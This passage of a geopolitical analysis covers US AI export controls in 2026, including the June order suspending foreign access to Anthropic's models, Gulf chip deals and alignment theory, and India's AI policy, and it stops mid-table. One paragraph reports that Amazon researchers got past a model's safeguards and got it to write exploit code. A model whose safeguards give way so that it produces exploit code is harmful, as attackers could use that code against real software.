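In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, a group meant to secure the AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. The United States, Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea signed its founding declaration. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined in January 2026 and India in February.

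The declaration is a political statement, not a treaty. Its signatories agree to reduce excessive dependence on single suppliers, to invest together and to keep sensitive technology away from countries of concern. It doesn't entitle them to chips or models. A member gets a place in American planning and perhaps some investment, and in return is expected to limit its dealings with China. The draft State Department letter on "duplicative initiatives" would have added a second expectation, that members not build rival arrangements.

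The United States put a more specific limit on allies' dealings with China in November 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, an interim rule in force since 19 November requires a licence for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Chinese developers had been renting Nvidia chips abroad that they could not import. The rule is aimed at China, but it affects data centres in other countries, whose owners may now have to choose between Chinese customers and American chips. This is a form of entrapment for the host countries. Unlike the June 2026 order, though, it is a published rule with a condition that companies can plan around.

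### The June 2026 cut-off

In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software. It kept the model from the public because attackers could use it too. By early June the members of this scheme, Project Glasswing, had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). On 2 June the company extended the scheme to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries.

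Anthropic did not name the countries, but the Financial Times identified 14 of them, according to Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*. They were Australia, Canada, India, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and eight in western Europe. None was in the Gulf. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that Anthropic also offered the European Union access after weeks of negotiation.

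On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and was open to everyone. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected Glasswing partners. In a letter Anthropic received three days later, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered it not to give either model to any foreign national without a licence, and threatened civil and criminal penalties.

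**Why service stopped for everyone.** The order applied to users by nationality, wherever they were. It covered a German engineer in California and Anthropic's own foreign employees, so blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. It had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic therefore switched off both models for all users, including Americans, and left its older models running.

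Lutnick's stated reason for the restrictions was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy Anthropic's models or obtain them through someone else, according to a Reuters report on his letter in iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter did not specify the security concern, and Bloomberg News, in a report republished by News Times (2026), found nothing in the letter to show why the restrictions were necessary. These accounts are compatible if Lutnick named a danger without giving evidence for it.

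The immediate cause was a report by Amazon researchers who had got round Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write exploit code. Anthropic says that weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could find the same flaws. The administration also blamed Anthropic's behaviour. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, reports that a senior official complained about how Anthropic had reacted to the government's concerns.

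**The legal basis.** The government did not publish the order. According to Just Security, the authority was most likely the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets Commerce tell a company privately that it needs a licence for a particular export. Commerce had regularly sent such "is informed" letters to companies selling chip technology to China. Four members of Congress, two from each party, understood that the order rested on a regulation about military intelligence, which fits the Reuters account. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they asked Lutnick to confirm this and to say whether openly available models had the same capability.

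Earlier letters used the same legal method but mostly concerned particular buyers, whereas this one covered every foreigner in the world. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) says the letter stretched laws about transferring technology to cover using it. Under the June order, a Polish bank could no longer use an American model even if the weights never left Virginia, which the diffusion rule would have allowed.

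On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a list of more than 100 American institutions. Their foreign employees could use it too, but foreign institutions could not, and he kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the 18-day-old licence requirement for both models, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Foreign Glasswing partners waited longer for Mythos 5 because Anthropic was still arranging their access with the government.

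*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised in return to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on how it releases future models. The Commerce Department can reimpose the restrictions if circumstances change or the company breaks its promises. Spencer Fane points out that the letter does not define these circumstances and that customers have no right to notice or appeal.

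### Which decisions were the government's?

From abroad these events could look like a single American decision, but several of the choices that affected allies were the companies' own.

| Date in 2026 | US government | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump sets up a voluntary review of new models before release | Anthropic extends Mythos Preview to about 150 more organisations |
| 9 June | None announced | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
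| 12 June | Commerce requires a licence for every foreign user | Anthropic stops both models for all users |
| 26 June | Commerce clears Mythos 5 for listed American institutions | OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 to a few partners at the government's request |
| 30 June to 1 July | Commerce lifts the controls but may reimpose them | Anthropic makes its promises and reopens Fable |
| 9 July | Commerce has completed its review of GPT-5.6 | OpenAI releases it to the public |

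The government did not order Anthropic to cut off Americans. Its order also did not name Mythos Preview, the older model that the foreign partners had been promised on 2 June, and Techzine reports that some participants kept it. Winter-Levy's description of an order to cut off all foreign access to Mythos is therefore a little too broad. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had been invited to join Glasswing but later learned that it could not. Techzine infers that Anthropic was deciding case by case with the export rules in mind.

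OpenAI's case is harder to classify. The company's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes a government request and objects to making such limits the long-term default. Winter-Levy writes that the government barred the release. Two weeks after the Anthropic order, OpenAI had good reason to expect an order if it refused a request. But Commerce does not seem to have issued one, and the limit also applied to most American users. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval*, reports that OpenAI made many changes during the review.

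The distinction matters when an ally chooses a remedy, because a second American supplier helps only if the refusal was the first company's own decision.

### A narrow security measure or proof of dependence?

There is a fairly strong case that this was a narrow measure. The order covered two models that one company had released three days earlier, so hardly any ministry could have come to rely on them. Lutnick said he was worried about Chinese and Russian intelligence. He asked allied governments for nothing, and he lifted the controls after the company, not its foreign customers, made concessions.

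The administration also had a dispute with Anthropic. Earlier in 2026 the company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a national security blacklist. This dispute makes it more likely that the order was partly about the company, and less likely that it was a message to allies.

But a measure aimed at Chinese spies did not need to cover Belgian hospitals. The government could have required licences only for countries of concern, or exempted the partners it trusted. Instead it treated friends and adversaries alike and readmitted American institutions first. Australia, Japan and South Korea had all signed the Pax Silica declaration, yet their citizens lost access too. The government may also have had a specific worry about an ally. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some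 US companies* (2026) reports American concern about a partner with close links to China, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company.

If Anthropic's tests are right, the security benefit was also small, because a Chinese model could already find the same flaws. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. Chatham House argues that denying allied safety institutes and defenders access to such models weakens the cooperation needed in a shared crisis.

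The two readings conflict less than they seem to, because one concerns why the government acted and the other what it was able to do. On the evidence so far, its motives probably had little to do with its allies. But it ended their access within hours, without consulting them, under an existing law, and a later president with worse motives could do the same.

### How each theory reads the record

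Walt would look for a change in how allies perceive American intentions. The diffusion rule ranked allies, but the United States withdrew it before it took effect. The June order hurt allies without demanding anything from them, so it suggests indifference more than hostility. Semafor reports that European officials and other allies were frustrated by their new dependence on decisions in Washington, which is a complaint about American power as much as about American aims. On this record alone, Walt should expect little balancing. But Trump had threatened some European governments with tariffs over Greenland in January, and a government that already suspected coercive intent could reasonably see the June order as a trial run for later coercion.

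**Schweller** would look at the expected reward, which rose in 2025 when quotas gave way to packages with government finance, then fell in June 2026, at least for access to models. Emirati users could not use Fable from a data centre in Virginia, and could not have used it from one in Abu Dhabi either. But the chips in Abu Dhabi would have kept working and could have run something else. An ally that joins for profit should therefore now value chips on its own soil more than a promise of model access. It also has less reason to expect that loyalty will earn better treatment, unless the "trusted partners" scheme that G7 governments discussed in June goes ahead.

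**Hedging theory** treats the episode as news about risk. Suppose, with invented figures, that a government had considered two possibilities: the United States would cut off its allies about once in 50 years (2% a year), or about once in five years (20% a year). It gave the first a 90% chance, so its estimate for any one year was

0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20% = 3.8%

A cut-off is ten times as likely under the second possibility. After seeing one, the government should raise the probability it gives that possibility from 10% to about 53%, and its estimate of the chance of another cut-off in the next year to about 11.5%.

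A higher probability does not necessarily mean the government should spend more on a fallback, because June may also change how severe it expects a cut-off to be. If it had expected one to cost €10 billion, its expected loss was €380 million a year. If it now expects short interruptions that leave older models running and cost €1 billion each, the expected loss falls to about €115 million. It rises above €380 million only if the government thinks a typical cut-off would cost more than about €3.3 billion. A single mild case is poor evidence of how severe the next one would be, particularly if hospitals and banks come to depend on the newest models in the meantime.

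The June order is useful for comparing the theories because it applied to every foreign country at once. The diffusion rule would have put France and Poland in different tiers, so any difference in their responses might only have reflected that. In June both faced the same order on the same evening, as did India and the Emirates. If their policies diverged afterwards, something else must explain it, such as their earlier dealings with Washington, the danger from their neighbours or how good their fallback options were.

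## The Gulf states

In the summer of 2023 the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia could buy technology from both China and the United States. Huawei had helped to build mobile networks in both countries, and American companies sold them the best chips. Both governments had money and cheap energy but no defence treaty with the United States. They had been repairing relations with Iran, the neighbour they most feared. The UAE sent its ambassador back to Tehran in 2022, and China brokered an agreement between Saudi Arabia and Iran in March 2023. In October 2023 the United States began to require licences to export advanced chips to the two countries, and both governments had to decide how much Chinese business they would give up to get them.

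### G42 drops its Chinese suppliers

Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. The company had used Huawei equipment and owned shares in Chinese companies, including TikTok's creator, ByteDance. In December 2023 its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times that G42 was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. The next month the chairman of the House of Representatives' China committee asked the Commerce Department to consider restricting G42. In February 2024 the company said it had sold its Chinese holdings, and in April Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board, and G42 agreed to run its applications on Microsoft's cloud.

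G42's break with China was less complete than it sounded, because Lunate, another Abu Dhabi fund chaired by Sheikh Tahnoun, reportedly took over the management of G42's China fund. The transfer kept some of the UAE's Chinese investments but moved them out of the company that needed American chips.

G42 was partly yielding to pressure, as in Walt's bandwagoning, because it was making concessions to recover access that the new licence requirement had taken away. But Microsoft's money was a new gain, and the UAE had refused a comparable demand two years earlier. In December 2021 it suspended talks on buying American F-35 fighters after Washington pressed it to remove Huawei from its mobile network. The Emiratis also objected to the price and to limits on using the aircraft, and replacing a national phone network would have been far more expensive than replacing one company's servers. Still,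 a government that mainly wanted protection should have found the fighters more tempting than the chips.

### What the 2025 agreements promised

The gains became much larger when President Trump visited the Gulf in May 2025. He and the Emirati president unveiled a plan for a 5-gigawatt (GW) AI campus in Abu Dhabi, the largest outside the United States. (Companies measure data centres by the electricity they can use.) According to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026), the campus at full capacity could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand. G42 would build it and American companies would help operate it.

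Most of this computing power is meant for foreign users. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), it is reserved for the big American cloud companies and other approved providers, which could serve nearly half the world's population from Abu Dhabi. Reuters reported at the time that the UAE might import up to 500,000 Nvidia chips a year, with a fifth going to G42.

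In return, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The White House said the American centres would be at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. Each gigawatt built in Abu Dhabi is therefore matched by at least one in America, so the UAE cannot close the gap through this agreement, however fast its campus grows.

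Saudi Arabia launched an AI company, Humain, through its Public Investment Fund the day before Trump arrived in Riyadh. Humain's first order from Nvidia was for 18,000 chips. Its partners are mostly American, including Nvidia, AMD, Amazon and Elon Musk's xAI, according to Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026).

The Gulf governments also promised to invest heavily in the United States. The UAE pledged $1.4 trillion over ten years, about a quarter of its annual output each year. Saudi Arabia raised its pledge from $600 billion to nearly $1 trillion in November 2025, and Qatar's sovereign fund announced $500 billion over a decade, roughly its total assets at the time. It seems unlikely that all of this money will arrive. The Public Investment Fund has told its companies to rely less on state money, and Humain is looking for outside investors (Hancock 2026, *Saudi AI giant races to fund data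 center expansion*).

Some of the Gulf's investment is real. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm, was among the first backers of Stargate, the American data-centre venture. The UAE also backs the American chipmaker GlobalFoundries, which will run two plants under a $21 billion US-Japan deal (Fitzgerald, 2026, *UAE-backed GlobalFoundries to run two chip plants under $21bn US-Japan deal*). But GlobalFoundries does not make leading AI chips, so its stake gives the UAE little to withhold in a dispute.

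### Licences and buildings by late 2026

G42 and Humain waited six months for their first large licences. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed each to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips (Hancock, 2026, *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk*). Humain had said earlier the same day that it planned to buy 600,000, so its licence covered about 6% of that.

The UAE did much better in July 2026. The Commerce Department moved it into an export group made up of NATO members and other allies. It is the only member of that group outside the international export-control regimes, and neither Saudi Arabia nor Israel belongs to it, according to Gulf Times' *US makes it easier to export certain military items, AI chips* (2026). The terms are in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026):

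- Emirati government agencies can import advanced chips without a licence and with no expiry date. State-owned companies and government contractors cannot.
- Eight American companies and their Emirati subsidiaries can do the same. They include Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle, but not Anthropic.
- G42 and its cloud subsidiary, Core42, can do so only until 6 April 2027. They must become American companies by then or apply again.
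- Everyone else in the UAE still needs a licence.

G42 has since held preliminary talks with American companies about selling them a majority stake. A consultant quoted by Hancock sees such a sale as a way to keep access to chips, and thinks Humain is seeking outside investors partly to prepare for a similar deal.

The rule also provided for favourable review of licence applications involving MGX. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that MGX had used a digital currency issued by a company linked to the Trump family to invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Senator Elizabeth Warren called on the commerce secretary to testify about the rule. Whether or not such dealings influenced the rule, they tie the UAE's access to one president, and a later president could cite them as a reason to withdraw it.

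| | Announced | Permitted | Built or financed by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | 5 GW campus, with a first phase of 1 GW | Up to 35,000 chips for G42 in 2025; no licence needed from July 2026 to April 2027 | First 0.2 GW still due by the end of the year |
| Saudi Arabia | 600,000 Nvidia chips; 1.9 GW by 2030 | Up to 35,000 chips for Humain in 2025 | Some AMD systems running; loans for chips using about 0.025 GW |

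The first 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi would be 4% of the planned campus. On 17 November 2026, IT Business Net's *Abu Dhabi’s 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power* (2026) still described them as due that year. The UAE had 476 megawatts of data centres of all kinds in operation, more than any other Gulf state, according to Al Bayan's *الإمارات تتصدر الخليج في قدرات مراكز البيانات بـ 476 ميغاواط* (2026).

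Humain's newest plan is to install about 27,000 Nvidia chips using up to 84 megawatts, or roughly 3.1 kilowatts per chip including cooling and other equipment. At that rate, the first 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi would hold about 64,000 chips, nearly twice G42's 2025 licence, and 600,000 chips would fill the 1.9 gigawatts that Humain wants by 2030. But 50 of the 84 megawatts are for an American customer that Humain has not named, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026).

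Saudi Arabia seems to expect more chips than it can get now. On 8 November Humain signed for loans of up to $667 million. The portion for chips covers about 25 MW, while a larger portion pays for power connections that could serve 1 GW, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026). Those connections would be useful whoever supplied the chips, whereas the UAE's promise to match its data centres with American ones is useful only to a partner of the United States.

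### What the Gulf kept with China

Most of the Gulf's business with China has nothing to do with AI. Saudi Arabia sold China about 1.6 million barrels of oil a day in 2024, several times what it sold to the United States. Qatar has 27-year contracts to supply Chinese companies with liquefied natural gas. Haacke and Ciorciari would not call this hedging, because these states would sell fuel to their biggest customers even if they trusted the United States completely. But the trade gives them a strong reason to avoid choosing sides on anything except AI.

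Even in AI, the separation from China is incomplete. The venture fund of Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, invested in the Chinese developer Zhipu in 2024, and in early 2025 Aramco was running a model from another Chinese company, DeepSeek, in its own data centre. Alibaba opened a second data centre in Dubai in October 2025, five months after the campus agreement. In September 2025 an Abu Dhabi university and G42 released K2 Think, a reasoning model built on Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen and run on chips from the American company Cerebras. The UAE's promise to cut AI ties with China evidently did not cover Chinese models that anyone can download.

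Huawei offered the UAE and Saudi Arabia a few thousand older AI chips in 2025, according to Bloomberg, and the Emiratis showed no interest. Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, has said his company will not buy from Huawei.

Some critics in Washington worry about a different connection, in which Chinese companies rent American chips in the Gulf. *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* (Mattone, 2026) reports this objection to the July rule. Core42's chief executive, by contrast, argued that the UAE's new status would strengthen AI security (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). The November 2026 rule on data centres with Chinese customers leaves Gulf companies less room to rent chips to Chinese companies.

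### The war with Iran

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran in February 2026, and Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. In April Iran's armed forces threatened Stargate UAE, the first phase of the campus, in a video that included a map of the site's supposed location. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and was targeted by Iran during the war.

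The war is a clear case of entrapment, since the Gulf states came under fire in a conflict their protector had started. Distance also still matters, since Iran is close enough to hit a data centre in Abu Dhabi.

The UAE is responding by changing the design of its data-centre campus rather than by moving away from the United States. According to The Straits Times, officials now expect to spread the campus across the country, bury some of it and add interceptors and jamming equipment. They may also put military data inside mountains. G42 says work is going as planned, and state-backed companies kept building after taking steps to protect their workers at the height of the war, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026).

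All this probably makes the UAE more dependent on American protection. A data centre full of American companies' equipment gives the United States a reason to defend the country and Iran a reason to attack it. Dispersing the campus reduces the damage one missile can do but leaves more sites to defend.

The United States eased the UAE's access to chips in July partly as a reward for its military help against Iran. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) lists support for the campaign among the reasons for the upgrade. The UAE also reaffirmed its promise to invest in American data centres.

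### Separate verdicts for chips, models and diplomacy

The questions used to distinguish between interpretations of Britain's nuclear bomb have different answers for each part of the UAE's policy. The last row of the table is partly a guess.

| Question | Chips | Models | Diplomacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could switch it off? | The United States could stop new chips, and American operators could refuse Emirati users | The United States could stop closed models but not downloaded ones | Nobody |
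| What did the UAE concede? | Chinese AI suppliers, investment in America and perhaps control of G42 | Little | Some freedom to deal with China on technology |
| Is there a second supplier? | None of any size | Yes, both Emirati and Chinese | Yes, for trade and some weapons |
| American power or Emirati exposure? | Raises both | Lowers exposure | Lowers exposure a little |
| What if access were guaranteed? | Take the chips and stop making concessions | Keep some models for Arabic and prestige | Change little |

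**On chips, the UAE is bandwagoning.** It gave up its alternative supplier, its money strengthens the American lead, and it may sell control of its main AI company to Americans to keep buying chips. Selling control would be harder to reverse than anything Britain gave up in 1948. Chatham House stresses that the UAE bargained well from a strong position, and the deal does look good for an ally that controls no chokepoint in the chip supply chain. But if the July permission lapses, G42 will need the consent of the US government, which imposed the licence requirements in 2023.

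Saudi Arabia is doing much the same as the UAE, but on worse terms. It has conceded less, since nobody has required Humain to become an American company, and it has received fewer chips.

Both states have a modest hedge in models. The UAE has published open-weight models called Falcon since 2023, and Humain has an Arabic model called Allam. In July 2026, four weeks after the United States lifted its ban on foreign users of Anthropic's newest models, G42 joined an alliance for open models started by Nvidia. *UAE's G42 joins Open Secure AI Alliance started by Nvidia* (Combs, 2026) quotes Peng Xiao calling open frontier models "essential". Joining requires little of G42, so it is weak evidence of a hedge. The models are better evidence, because G42 could keep running them on chips it already had. It could not count on the rest of the campus, where American operators would have to obey an American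 order. Chips that ministries import under the exemption for government agencies and run themselves would be the safest place for a fallback. It is not clear that any ministry has practised switching to one.

**Diplomacy** is where hedging theory fits best, although the UAE and Saudi Arabia hedge differently. The UAE joined BRICS, a group that includes China and Russia, in January 2024, and the American-led Pax Silica two years later. *India-UAE pact challenges dominance of American tech giants* (Ghosh, June 2026) described G42's agreement to install a supercomputer in India as a challenge to American companies, but the supercomputer's chips come from Cerebras, so American export rules could still apply. Saudi Arabia was not among the early members of Pax Silica. It signed an AI partnership with the United States in November 2025, two months after a mutual defence agreement with Pakistan,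 a nuclear power that buys most of its weapons from China. The defence agreement addresses the fear of abandonment much more directly than a trade deal could.

Kuik classifies the UAE as a hedger, while Chatham House describes it as aligned. Both can be right, because Kuik is describing the UAE's foreign policy as a whole and Chatham House is describing only the country's approach to AI.

### Profit or protection?

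The Gulf states' alignment with the United States on AI did not at first follow the danger from Iran, as it should have if they were aligning mainly in exchange for protection. G42 turned to the United States in 2023 and 2024, when the UAE and Saudi Arabia were on better terms with Iran than they had been for years, and the UAE agreed to the campus nine months before the war. Both states still had reason to worry, since drones and missiles had hit Saudi oil plants in 2019 and Yemen's Iran-backed Houthis had attacked Abu Dhabi in 2022. But they had been just as worried in 2021, when the UAE let the F-35 deal go.

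Qatar is a useful comparison because it lies just as close to Iran and also depends on American forces, so a need for protection should have led it to make similar concessions over AI. It joined Pax Silica at about the same time as the UAE, but it started a national AI company only in December 2025 and has not offered the United States anything like a share in G42. Qatar was less ambitious about AI, which is the explanation Schweller's theory would suggest. The comparison is imperfect because Qatar hosts the largest American base in the region and may feel that it has already done enough to secure its protection.

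Schweller explains the 2025 chip deals better than Walt does, although the UAE, unlike the states Schweller calls jackals, is not seizing territory. Walt explains more of what has happened since February 2026. Iran became a more obvious threat, the UAE helped the United States against it, and the two Gulf states' AI and defence relationships became harder to separate. Hedging with a strong tilt describes their foreign policy as a whole, but it would be misleading for chips, where neither state has an alternative.

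### Are the rulers protecting themselves?

These explanations all treat a state as having one set of interests. The political scientist Steven David argued in *Explaining Third World Alignment* (1991) that this is often wrong where governments are weak or lack legitimacy. Their leaders are more likely to lose power, or their lives, to a coup or revolt than to a foreign army, so they choose the outside power most likely to keep them in office, and may appease a lesser enemy to resist a more dangerous one. David called this omnibalancing. One of his examples was Mengistu Haile Mariam of Ethiopia, who turned to the Soviet Union in 1977, while it was still arming neighbouring Somalia, because he needed help against his enemies at home.

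Under omnibalancing, it matters who benefits from the Gulf's AI deals. The man who controls G42 also runs the UAE's national security. Both ruling families spend heavily on their citizens and need new income for when oil earns less. A former American official quoted in The Straits Times called the war an "economic earthquake" for states that had marketed themselves as safe havens, and rulers whose legitimacy depends on prosperity have good reason to keep building.

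But the same fear can lead to different strategies. Telci and Rakipoğlu (2021), in *Hedging as a Survival Strategy for Small States*, argue that Gulf rulers favour hedging to protect their regimes from threats. Their case study is Kuwait, which strengthened military cooperation with China and Turkey while keeping its ties with the United States and Saudi Arabia. If the wish to stay in power led Kuwait to hedge and Abu Dhabi to give up its Chinese suppliers, it can't explain why they chose differently.

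Omnibalancing also fits some of the details badly. A ruler who mainly feared his own people would have little reason to put so much computing power in the hands of American companies, which answer to American courts and Congress, when China would probably ask fewer questions about how he used it. The better explanation for choosing American companies is that the United States had the chips. David's theory may explain why the rulers want AI so much, but it explains less well where they buy it.

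The sale of G42 could test omnibalancing, which predicts that a ruling family that puts its own security first will refuse to give up real control of a company so close to its security services. If American owners take over and can overrule Sheikh Tahnoun, that would cast serious doubt on the theory. It would be consistent with the theory if G42 became American on paper while he continued to run it.

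### What evidence would change the verdict?

The deadline of 6 April 2027 is also the best test of whether the UAE joined for profit. The UAE could get far fewer chips if the permission lapses or Congress passes one of the chip-control bills that lawmakers were pressing for in November 2026. If it joined for profit, it should then start to withhold its investments and reconsider Chinese suppliers, at least once they have chips to sell. If it kept all its promises for little in return while Iran remained dangerous, protection would look like the better explanation. A lasting peace with Iran would test that explanation, because an ally that joined for protection should then become less generous.

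Records of the negotiations could settle the matter sooner. If they show that the United States threatened in 2024 or 2025 to withdraw troops or stop selling weapons unless G42 dropped Huawei, the UAE was yielding, and Walt was right about the chips as well.

The UAE and Saudi Arabia would be hedging on chips, rather than bandwagoning, if they placed a large order with Huawei while American chips were still available. The evidence for the verdict on models is thinner. That verdict would be wrong if, during the next cut-off, Emirati and Saudi ministries could not do their work on Falcon, Allam or a downloaded Chinese model, because the two states would then have had national models but no working fallback.

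## India

India began shutting out Chinese technology three years before the UAE's G42 did, and it got no American chips in return. In June 2020 Indian and Chinese soldiers fought in the Galwan Valley, on their disputed Himalayan border, and 20 Indians and at least four Chinese died. Two weeks later India banned 59 Chinese apps, including TikTok.

India has mostly not hedged between American and Chinese AI suppliers, because China is a stronger neighbour with troops on the border. Under hedging theory, one would otherwise expect India to be the American partner most likely to use both. It buys weapons from both Russia and the United States, and its governments have avoided binding alliances for most of the country's history.

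### Strategic autonomy

Strategic autonomy is India's policy of working with many powers while staying free to disagree with any of them. It grew out of non-alignment, under which Jawaharlal Nehru, the first prime minister, kept India out of both Cold War blocs. The policy allows India to lean to one side. In August 1971, with a war against Pakistan approaching, India signed a treaty with the Soviet Union that committed the two countries to consult if either was attacked. Today India belongs to both the Quad, with the United States, Japan and Australia, and BRICS, whose members include China and Russia.

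India also has some experience of being refused American computers. In 1987 the United States sold India a Cray supercomputer for weather forecasting, but refused to sell the more powerful model India wanted, fearing it would be used to design nuclear weapons. The next year India set up an institute to build its own supercomputer. The institute finished the PARAM 8000 in 1991, but the machine used British-designed processors, so India still depended on a foreign supplier.

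Russia is India's oldest hedge against American pressure. It supplied 36% of the weapons India imported in 2020–24, down from 72% a decade earlier, and more than a third of India's imported crude oil in 2024. President Vladimir Putin visited Delhi in December 2025. But Russia has no advanced AI chips to sell, so these ties help protect India's supply of weapons and fuel without helping it equip its data centres.

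### What India shut out, and what it still buys from China

The app ban was one of several measures. In April 2020 India had made investors from neighbouring countries seek government approval, a rule aimed mainly at China. In July it made companies from those countries register before bidding for public contracts. In 2021 it left the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE out of its 5G trials and told telephone companies to buy new equipment only from sources it trusted.

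India restricted Chinese suppliers after a border clash, before the United States began rationing AI chips. That timing makes the restrictions look like Walt's balancing against a nearby threat, unlike the Emirati bargain over chips. In *India Signs the Pax Silica*, Bhandari (2026) predicts that if India bars Chinese companies from its AI supply chain, it will do so for its own reasons, as with Huawei, and not because Washington asked.

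The exclusion has large gaps. India still imports more than $100 billion of Chinese goods a year, including many of the components in its electronics. Bhandari warns that Indian companies may prefer cheap Chinese hardware for AI too, though Chinese manufacturers are currently too busy meeting demand at home. The restrictions also don't cover models that anyone can download. In January 2025 the information technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said India would host the Chinese developer DeepSeek's models on Indian servers. At about the same time the finance ministry told its staff not to use ChatGPT or DeepSeek on office computers, treating the American and Chinese products alike.

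Relations with China have also improved. Prime Minister Narendra Modi visited China in August 2025 for the first time in seven years, days after the United States doubled its tariffs on India. Direct flights resumed that autumn. This hedging was diplomatic and did not bring Huawei into India's 5G networks.

Excluding Huawei has little effect on India's access to AI chips for now, because Huawei makes so few. The exclusion will matter more if China ever has chips to spare. The UAE could then credibly threaten to buy them, but an Indian government that made the same threat would have to explain why it trusted Huawei with AI after excluding it from the country's telephone networks.

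### Indian models on American chips

The IndiaAI Mission, which the cabinet approved in March 2024, is the government's main AI programme. Its budget is 103.7 billion rupees (about $1.25 billion at the time) over five years. By June 2026 it had made more than 38,000 chips available to Indian researchers and companies at subsidised prices, according to Kumar's *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development*. American companies, including Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Amazon and Google, designed the chips, as Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) reports.

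*Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026), the news agency ANI's summary of a government reply to parliament in August, reports that the government chose 20 proposals for Indian models under the mission. The Indian company Sarvam has released two of these models, with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters. The larger is about a tenth of the size of Kimi K2, a Chinese open-weight model from 2025. The government also approved 9.3 million hours of chip time for 237 projects. All 38,000 chips running together would supply that in about ten days, so either the model developers are using most of the capacity under separate arrangements or much of it is available to others. The title of Business Standard's article suggests that some will go to foreign companies.

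The most useful hedge in the reply is a smaller item, a computer of about 1.1 exaflops (1.1 billion billion calculations a second) that the government has ordered for its own data centre in Delhi. If that figure refers to the arithmetic normally used in AI training, it equals the output of roughly 1,100 Nvidia H100 chips. That is not enough to train a frontier model, but it could run a fallback for a number of ministries.

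American companies are spending far more in India than the mission is. In late 2025 Google announced $15 billion over five years for an AI centre in Visakhapatnam, and Microsoft announced $17.5 billion by 2029, together 26 times the mission's budget. Amazon promised $35 billion by 2030, but that covers all its Indian businesses. Indian customers of the Visakhapatnam centre could keep their data in the country, but an American order could end their access, as it could in Abu Dhabi. Business Today's *India’s AI dream runs on a stack it does not control* (2026) adds that India depends on foreign software frameworks as well as foreign chips.

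India is also trying to make chips. In July 2026 the cabinet approved 1.27 trillion rupees for a second semiconductor programme, about 12 times the mission's budget, citing national security as one reason (Business Today, *Cabinet approves Semicon 2.0 with budget outlay of ₹1.27 lakh crore*, 2026). But the country's first large chip factory, which the Tata group is building in Gujarat, will use much older processes than leading AI chips need.

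### The tariff dispute

In 2025 the United States coerced India more openly than almost any other partner, but over trade and oil, not AI. According to the National Law Review, President Trump announced a "reciprocal" tariff in April, raised it to 25%, and added another 25% from 27 August because India was buying Russian oil.

| When | Extra US tariff on most Indian goods | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
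| August 2025 | 25%, then 50% | Trade deficit, then Russian oil |
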